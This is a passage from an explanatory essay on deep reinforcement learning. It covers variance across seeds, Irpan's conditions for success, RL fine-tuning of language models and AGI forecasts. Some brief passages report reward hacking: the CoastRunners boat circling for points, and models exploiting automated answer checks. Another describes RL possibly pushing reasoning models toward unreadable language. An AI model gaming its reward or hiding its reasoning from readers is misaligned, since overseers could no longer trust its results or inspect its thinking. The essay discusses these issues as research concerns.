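runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With the guide's own σ of about 5 percentage points, a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per method, 3 points take 44, and 2 points take 99. "Almost nobody runs a hundred seeds", it notes. The answer depends heavily on σ. If σ was really about 1 point in the *MLToolBench* experiment, the formula gives only four runs for a 2-point gain.

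### Where extra runs help

Faster simulators have made it practical to do more runs on some tasks. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which simulated bodies must earn reward while keeping a separate measure of unsafe behaviour below a limit. The simulation runs on a graphics processor, and an evaluation that would have taken close to a year with an older benchmark took two weeks.

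Tomilin and colleagues trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. On average, the 95% interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. It narrowed slowly after that, so they used ten seeds for most of their results. On two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree, and a researcher who stopped at three would have had no sign of a problem.

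More training runs help only if the uncertainty comes from training. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) measured how much came from evaluation. In its task, an agent that sees part of a small grid has 32 steps to pick up a red ball. Reveron-Fonseca trained 30 agents with an LSTM (a network with memory) and 30 with a smaller network without memory, then tested each finished agent three more times on the same 64 maps.

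The LSTM agents succeeded 84% of the time and the others 59%. Evaluation noise accounted for 16% of the variance between LSTM runs and 37% of the variance between the others. Each agent was also judged to have "acquired" the task or not, based on two successive tests during training. Evaluation noise accounted for much more of the variance in that judgment, an estimated 76%, and repeating the tests changed it for eight of the 30 LSTM agents.

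The number of seeds needed to detect a difference therefore depends on the measure:

| Measure | 20-point gap | 10-point gap | 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at the end of training | 3 | 11 | 43 |
| Average success during training | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Verdict on whether the agent acquired the task | 24 | 93 | 369 |

Evaluating each agent three times would cut the 93 seeds to 46, but the 43 only to 36. These numbers come from one task, one algorithm and very small networks, so other researchers can reuse the method but not the seed counts.

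### What more runs cannot repair

With enough runs and equal scoring rules, researchers can avoid most false rankings caused by luck, but they can still get a ranking wrong for other reasons, such as a badly chosen setting. In the *CRAX* comparison, the FOCOPS algorithm did best on a task where the agent pushes a block to a goal. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered PPO's clipping limit from 0.3 to 0.1, three algorithms built on PPO roughly tripled their reward and overtook FOCOPS. Running more seeds at 0.3 would only have made the original ranking look more certain.

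A real difference can also be given the wrong explanation. The 25-point lead of Reveron-Fonseca's LSTM agents appeared on 29 of 30 seeds and looked like a benefit of memory. But in a second experiment, a network without memory came within 3.3 points of the LSTM when it was the same size and was given the current step number. Most of the advantage had come from knowing how much time was left, which more runs of the original agents would not have revealed.

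More runs also don't make an agent reliable. A hundred runs can show that an algorithm fails about 30% of the time, but the next run will still fail with the same probability. On the hardest *CRAX* tasks, the interval stayed near 30% of the mean even with 20 seeds, because agents sometimes failed to learn anything useful. In *Temporal-Causal Inference*, even 50 successes in 50 runs were compatible with a failure rate of about 7%.

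The interquartile mean can hide such failures. If an agent scores 900 in 80 runs on a single task and 0 in the other 20, its mean is 720 but its interquartile mean is 900, because the interquartile mean discards the lowest quarter of runs, which includes all the failures. When reliability matters, Jordan and colleagues recommend a measure that includes the worst runs. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend a chart of the share of runs above each possible score, which would show these failures.

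Someone who needs only one good agent can train several and keep the best. If each run works 70% of the time, at least one of three runs will succeed 97% of the time, but training three agents takes three times the compute. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this amounts to a different algorithm, so measuring its performance requires repeating the whole procedure, including the selection. Lowering the failure rate of a single run requires changing the agent itself, for example with Bjorck and colleagues' normalisation.

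## The conditions under which it worked, and what the critics predicted

In the second half of his essay, Irpan asked which tasks suit deep RL. He looked for practical uses outside research and found only two, both at Google. One cut the power consumption of data centres, and the other, AutoML Vision, designed image classifiers. Clark had asked for examples on Twitter the year before, with a similar result. Irpan then listed the projects where deep RL had learned something impressive or beaten comparable earlier work, and looked for what they had in common.

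### Five conditions

Irpan found five properties that made learning easier. A project didn't need all of them, but the more it had, the better.

The most obvious condition is nearly unlimited experience. Programs that play Atari, Go or chess can play as many games as their computers have time for, so it matters less that they learn slowly. Plentiful experience also helps with exploration. At ten seconds per attempt, a robot would take about four months to make the million random attempts that a twenty-move corridor requires. A simulator running 4,096 copies at the same speed would take about 43 minutes.

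Simplifying the problem also helps, and Irpan considered it a sensible way to begin. OpenAI's first bot for Dota 2, a team battle game, played only the early part of one-against-one matches, with the same character on both sides and a fixed list of items to buy. A bot for the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee reached superhuman level with one character on one stage. A smaller problem has fewer poor behaviours for a bot to get stuck in and requires less generalisation, but success on it doesn't show that a bot can play the full game. In April 2019 OpenAI's later bot, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions at the five-a-side game, though still with a pool of only 17 characters.

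In self-play, the agent controls both sides of a competitive game. The opponent is always about as good as the agent, so the agent wins about half its games and can learn from the difference between wins and losses. A beginner facing an expert would lose every time and learn as little as the brick-stacking arm did from its sparse reward. Irpan suspected that the two sides have to learn at the same pace, because a player that gets far ahead exploits its weak opponent and overfits to it. In a later post about AI timelines, Irpan (2024) wrote that self-play had worked only in game-like environments that reset quickly, ran faster than real time, contained at most a few hundred different entities, and had a true reward that was neither too easy nor too hard to earn.

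The last two conditions concern the reward. Ideally it is clean: the agent can learn from it but can't game it. Go gives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no partial credit. If the designer has to shape the reward, Irpan advised making it rich, so that feedback comes often and soon after the action. The Smash bot received a reward for every hit that landed. Only a few recent actions could have caused a hit, whereas any of a thousand actions might have decided a match.

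A rich reward helps an agent get started but doesn't stop it from exploiting the reward. The boat in CoastRunners also had plenty of experience and frequent points, and it learned from them to circle the lagoon.

Irpan drew the conditions from a list of successes that he admitted was subjective, and he didn't check how many failures also met the conditions. His own Pendulum task met most of them, yet training still failed in three runs out of ten. Meeting several conditions is therefore a good reason to try deep RL, but it doesn't guarantee success.

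### A network that designed networks

Irpan's worked example was neural architecture search, in which one network learns to design others. Each action is a design choice, and each episode produces one complete design. The system then trains the new network, and the reward is that network's accuracy on validation images it was not trained on. According to Irpan, the version Barret Zoph and Quoc Le published in 2017 matched the best designs of the time after 12,800 attempts.

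Irpan called 12,800 examples very sample-efficient compared with the millions needed elsewhere. But each example took a lot of computation, because the system had to train a whole network to get one reward. If each network took an hour on one processor, training all 12,800 would take almost a year and a half.

Using accuracy as the reward explains much of the success. Almost any working network classifies some images correctly, so even early designs get a useful score, and the search can detect an improvement from 70% to 71%. Accuracy is also close to what the designer wants.

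Irpan suggested another reason. A study of hyperparameters had found that their effects were nearly independent, and he thought the same might be true of design choices. Suppose a design involves ten choices with four options each. There are about a million possible designs, but if each choice has a separate effect, the search only has to learn 40 effects. A good choice then raises the score whatever the others are, which makes it easier to tell which choices improved the score. Irpan acknowledged that this part of the explanation rests on an analogy.

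Even this reward depends slightly on luck. If 12,800 networks each had a true accuracy of 95% and the validation set held 5,000 images, the luckiest network might score about a percentage point too high. Researchers can correct for this by testing the top-scoring network on new images, which is much easier than fixing a flawed reward function for a robot arm.

Irpan treated this case as an exception because so many conditions favoured deep RL. He concluded that deep RL was "currently not a plug-and-play technology".

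### How the forecasts fared

Irpan also described several plausible ways, in his view, that deep RL might improve. He gave no dates or probabilities, so readers can check which ones came about but cannot score his judgement precisely.

He doubted that faster hardware would fix everything but expected it to make slow learning matter less. This has happened in robot walking. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues simulated thousands of four-legged robots at once on one graphics processor. They trained a policy for flat ground in under four minutes and one for uneven ground in 20, then transferred the result to a real robot. By Irpan's estimate, the obstacle-course walkers of Heess and colleagues had taken 6,400 processor hours. The bodies and courses differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still,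 a researcher who can finish a run in 20 minutes can try many rewards, settings and seeds in a day. The method depends on a good simulator, which many tasks lack.

Irpan also hoped for learned world models, networks that predict what will happen after each action. An agent can use one to plan, or to practise on imagined experience. In 2018 he wrote, "Everyone wants to do it, not many people know how," and thought that models of images were usually too hard to learn. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), by Ye, Liu and colleagues, presented EfficientZero, an agent that plans with such a model. After about two hours of play per game, its median score over 26 games was 109% of the human level. Rainbow had needed 83 hours to reach 100%, although on a larger set of 57 games. DreamerV3 also learns a world model. As Irpan hoped, world models have reduced the experience agents need, though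 planning with them adds computation.

The forecast that rewards could be learned had already partly come true. Irpan cited 2017 work in which Christiano and colleagues trained agents on comparisons made by people. Developers later used the same approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to make language models more helpful. By January 2024, people working on RLHF were telling Irpan that almost any RL algorithm gave acceptable results if the preference data was good. Much of the difficulty had therefore moved from the algorithm to the data.

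Transfer learning, which uses experience of old tasks to learn new ones faster, took longer. In 2018 Irpan called it "absolutely the future", but in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (2020) he reported that progress had been slower than he expected. He was unimpressed by a well-known 2019 result, in which OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a Rubik's Cube. The training varied properties of the simulation, such as friction and size, so that the real hand would seem like one more variation. The real hand solved the cube 60% of the time when 15 turns of a face were enough, and 20% of the time on the hardest scrambles. To Irpan, the paper read like a year spent discovering which properties to vary for this one task, which meant that people had done much of the generalising.

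Training on huge collections of text eventually provided transfer between tasks. Irpan recalled in 2024 that researchers had once been excited when learning five tasks sped up a sixth. By then, large language models could attempt a wide range of tasks without specific training, and as far as he knew, nobody used specialised transfer methods such as PCGrad. In 2018 he had also wanted a good prior, a starting point that already reflects how the real world works. He had hoped that metalearning (learning how to learn from many tasks) would supply it, but predicting text turned out to be a more general source.

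### Reinforcement learning as the last step

Irpan's most successful forecast was that reinforcement learning would, in the long run, become a way to fine-tune networks already trained by another method. His example was AlphaGo. He used to make this prediction when people called deep RL inefficient, and would add that training from scratch was "insane" but useful for comparing algorithms.

In 2024 he wrote, "I got my wish, except I'm not happy about it." RL had become a minor part of training. Developers with spare computing power could usually gain more from further pretraining or supervised fine-tuning than from searching for a better RL algorithm, and robotics researchers were moving towards training robots to imitate demonstrations. Yann LeCun had predicted something similar in a 2016 talk, comparing machine learning to a cake with reinforcement learning as the cherry on top.

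Reinforcement learning (RL) soon took on a larger role. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model trained with RL to work through a problem at length before answering. By the end of 2025, according to Willison (2025), nearly every major AI laboratory had models of this kind. Willison also quotes Karpathy, an earlier critic, describing RL on automatically checked answers as a major new stage of training.

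Pretraining makes this possible because the model can sometimes succeed before it has received any reward. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose there are 50,000 tokens to choose from and the correct answer is a particular string of five. A network with random weights would write it about once in 3 × 10²³ attempts. A pretrained model has been trained on worked solutions to similar problems, so it might succeed once in a hundred attempts. In 64 attempts, it would then have a 47% chance of succeeding at least once.

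A common training method compares several answers to the same problem and uses their average reward in place of a value estimate. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, so the update makes the successful reasoning more likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem, as with the arm that never stacked its bricks. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves sometimes but not always.

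McLaughlin points out in *The Problem with Reasoners* that an agent trained from scratch would struggle with advanced mathematics even with frequent rewards, because it would first have to learn language. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* describes o1 as bringing exploration to language-model training. The model explores by trying different lines of reasoning, most of which at least make sense, whereas an untrained robot explores by moving its joints at random.

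In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first showing it worked examples of long reasoning. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, the success rate for single attempts rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The starting rate is as important as the final one because about one attempt in six already succeeded, so training had plenty of successes to reinforce.

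### New abilities or better use of old ones

If a model must already succeed sometimes for training to work, training may only make it better at finding answers it could already produce. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

Suppose a pretrained model solves each of two problems in 5% of its attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 45%, but the range of problems it can solve has narrowed. Given 100 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

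In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the originals when each had one attempt at a problem, but the originals did better when both had many. One objection is that a model with many attempts can succeed by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 63% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,000 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind some of the correct answers to check that the original models had not just been lucky.

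*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion after training a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that the original model could not solve in any number of attempts. The gains tended to be largest on tasks where the original was weakest. The two papers are compatible if short training mostly sharpens existing abilities and longer training on varied problems can add new ones. They also used different models and tasks, so training length may not be the only reason their results differ.

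The distinction matters less for long tasks. If a model gets each step of a 20-step task right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it completes the task 82% of the time. The model could already do each step some of the time, but users would reasonably say it had gained an ability.

Other models can then learn this ability by supervised learning on the successful attempts that reinforcement learning found, without any reinforcement learning of their own. Willison (2025) quoted the observation that about 800,000 samples of good reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 were enough to teach other models to reason.

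Fine-tuning eases several of the old complaints. The model needs less luck to find its first success, and separate runs can give similar results, as they did in the *MLToolBench* experiment. But it still needs a good reward. Willison (2025) quotes an April 2025 comment that RL had until recently been limited to mathematics, logic and code, and had just spread to factual questions that a model answers by searching. All these areas have a fairly clean reward, but models still exploit the checks.

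Slow feedback is another limit. According to Wiblin's 2026 interview with Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, developers were running reinforcement learning over attempts that lasted a week at most. With week-long attempts, an algorithm that waited for each batch to finish before updating could make only about 52 updates a year.

### Two replies from the Technion

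Tessler replied to Irpan in 2020, when most deep RL still started from random weights. Acknowledging that people mean different things by "works," Tessler counted deep RL as not working if some seeds succeeded but many failed utterly. Tessler thought this was no longer a major problem, thanks to better algorithms and the ability to train in many simulations at once. The two also disagreed about the Rubik's Cube hand. Tessler cited it as evidence that agents could cope with situations they had not seen in training, while Irpan saw it as mostly the result of human effort.

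Tessler's own experiments show that tuning still mattered. They varied the discount factor γ in TD3, a successor to DDPG. An agent plans roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. On Hopper, 0.99 worked best, because lower values made the agent too short-sighted and higher ones made training unstable. Swimmer needed a higher value. Earlier papers had reported that TD3 failed completely on Humanoid, but with a little tuning it matched much more complicated algorithms. Tessler concluded that it was unclear whether new algorithms owed their results to their ideas or to the extra tuning.

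Later evidence suggests that Tessler declared the seed problem solved too early. In 2026, Tanaka and Mahmood still saw PPO fail often on one task, though they did not use the tuning and parallel training that Tessler's claim partly relied on. The claim is more convincing for a well-tuned agent in a fast simulator than for deep RL in general.

The other Technion essay, Shie Mannor's *Why does reinforcement learning not work (for you)?*, has a different complaint. Mannor asks why reinforcement learning has no equivalent of ResNet, a standard image network that gives an engineer most of the desired performance for little effort. The answer, in Mannor's view, is that researchers concentrate on algorithms when most of the work lies in defining the right problem. A system for real use should meet five requirements:

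- It can explain its actions.
- It adapts to new conditions.
- It recognises when it is performing badly.
- Engineers can test it and replace its parts.
- It improves with more data and computation.

Mannor argues that researchers had mostly worked on the last of these, and that Go and Dota 2 were great exercises in scaling but brought the field little closer to systems that act in the real world. A self-driving car, for example, must know when to hand control back to its driver, and its makers must be able to update one component without breaking the others, but higher game scores don't help with either problem.

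The essay offers examples but no measurements, yet it identifies a problem missing from Irpan's list. An agent could learn quickly, reproduce its results on every seed and still be unfit for use in a car. Reasoning models seem to meet the first requirement better than DQN did, because they write out their reasoning. But a reward for correct answers does not encourage readable reasoning, and Irpan (2024), in an essay on o1, warned that reinforcement learning might erode this advantage. Users had reported that summaries of o1's reasoning switched into Chinese or Sanskrit without explanation. Irpan speculated that pressure to fit more thinking into fewer tokens was pushing the model away from language people can read.

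### What it meant for general AI

Irpan has published three sets of forecasts for when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. He defines AGI as an AI system that matches or exceeds humans at almost all economically valuable work. His first timelines post gave his forecasts from 2015 and 2020, and he revised them in January 2024.

| Chance of AGI | Forecast in 2015 | Forecast in 2020 | Forecast in 2024 |
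|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | by 2045 | by 2035 | by 2028 |
| 50% | by 2050 | by 2045 | by 2045 |
| 90% | by 2070 | by 2070 | by 2070 |

Over nine years, the 10% date moved 17 years earlier, but the 90% date didn't change. Irpan called the 2020 dates a gut feeling and said his reasons for changing them mattered more than the exact years.

Deep RL had little to do with the change. In 2020 Irpan wrote that it had improved slightly faster than he expected, but he was more impressed by learning from unlabelled data and by GPT-3, an early large language model. He also thought he had underestimated how much research tools would improve. He reasoned that researchers always work on problems that don't have good tools yet, so their tools "will always feel janky", and he warned against using that to argue anything about timelines. The warning applies to his 2018 essay too, because his six weeks of debugging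 NAF showed that deep RL was hard to use at the time but not how long it would stay hard.

Irpan also changed his view of computing power. In 2015 he guessed that half of progress towards AGI would come from more computing and half from better algorithms. He had raised computing's share to 65% by 2020 and to about 80% by 2024. In 2020 he imagined a path to early AGI in which a useful app built on a large language model would earn enough money to pay for larger models, but he thought it unlikely because it depended on so many things succeeding. In 2024 he wrote that "everything I thought was unlikely came true". He had also expected it to be very hard to give a text predictor anything like intent, but supervised training on examples of instructions proved enough for a model to follow them. A tuned model could outperform an untuned one more than a hundred times its size.

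The complaints of 2018 were therefore good evidence against one route to general AI, in which a single algorithm learns every task from reward alone. They provided little evidence about routes that begin with another kind of training, and they didn't rule out an important role for reinforcement learning later.

Irpan's concern about rewards has outlasted his doubts about progress. By December 2024 he was working on AI safety, and he compared two hypothetical systems of equal, human-level ability. One was trained mostly by supervised learning, with some RL at the end, and the other mostly by RL and search. He guessed that the first was 5 to 50 times more likely to be aligned, meaning its goals would match what people intended. He thought RLHF had mostly stayed on track because it penalised models for moving too far from their supervised starting point and had needed to change them only in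 shallow ways. A system trained mainly by RL would depend much more on its designers writing the right reward.

In August 2026, Irpan (2026) gave no new dates for AGI but wrote that AI showed no obvious signs of slowing down and that "model misbehavior does not feel handled".
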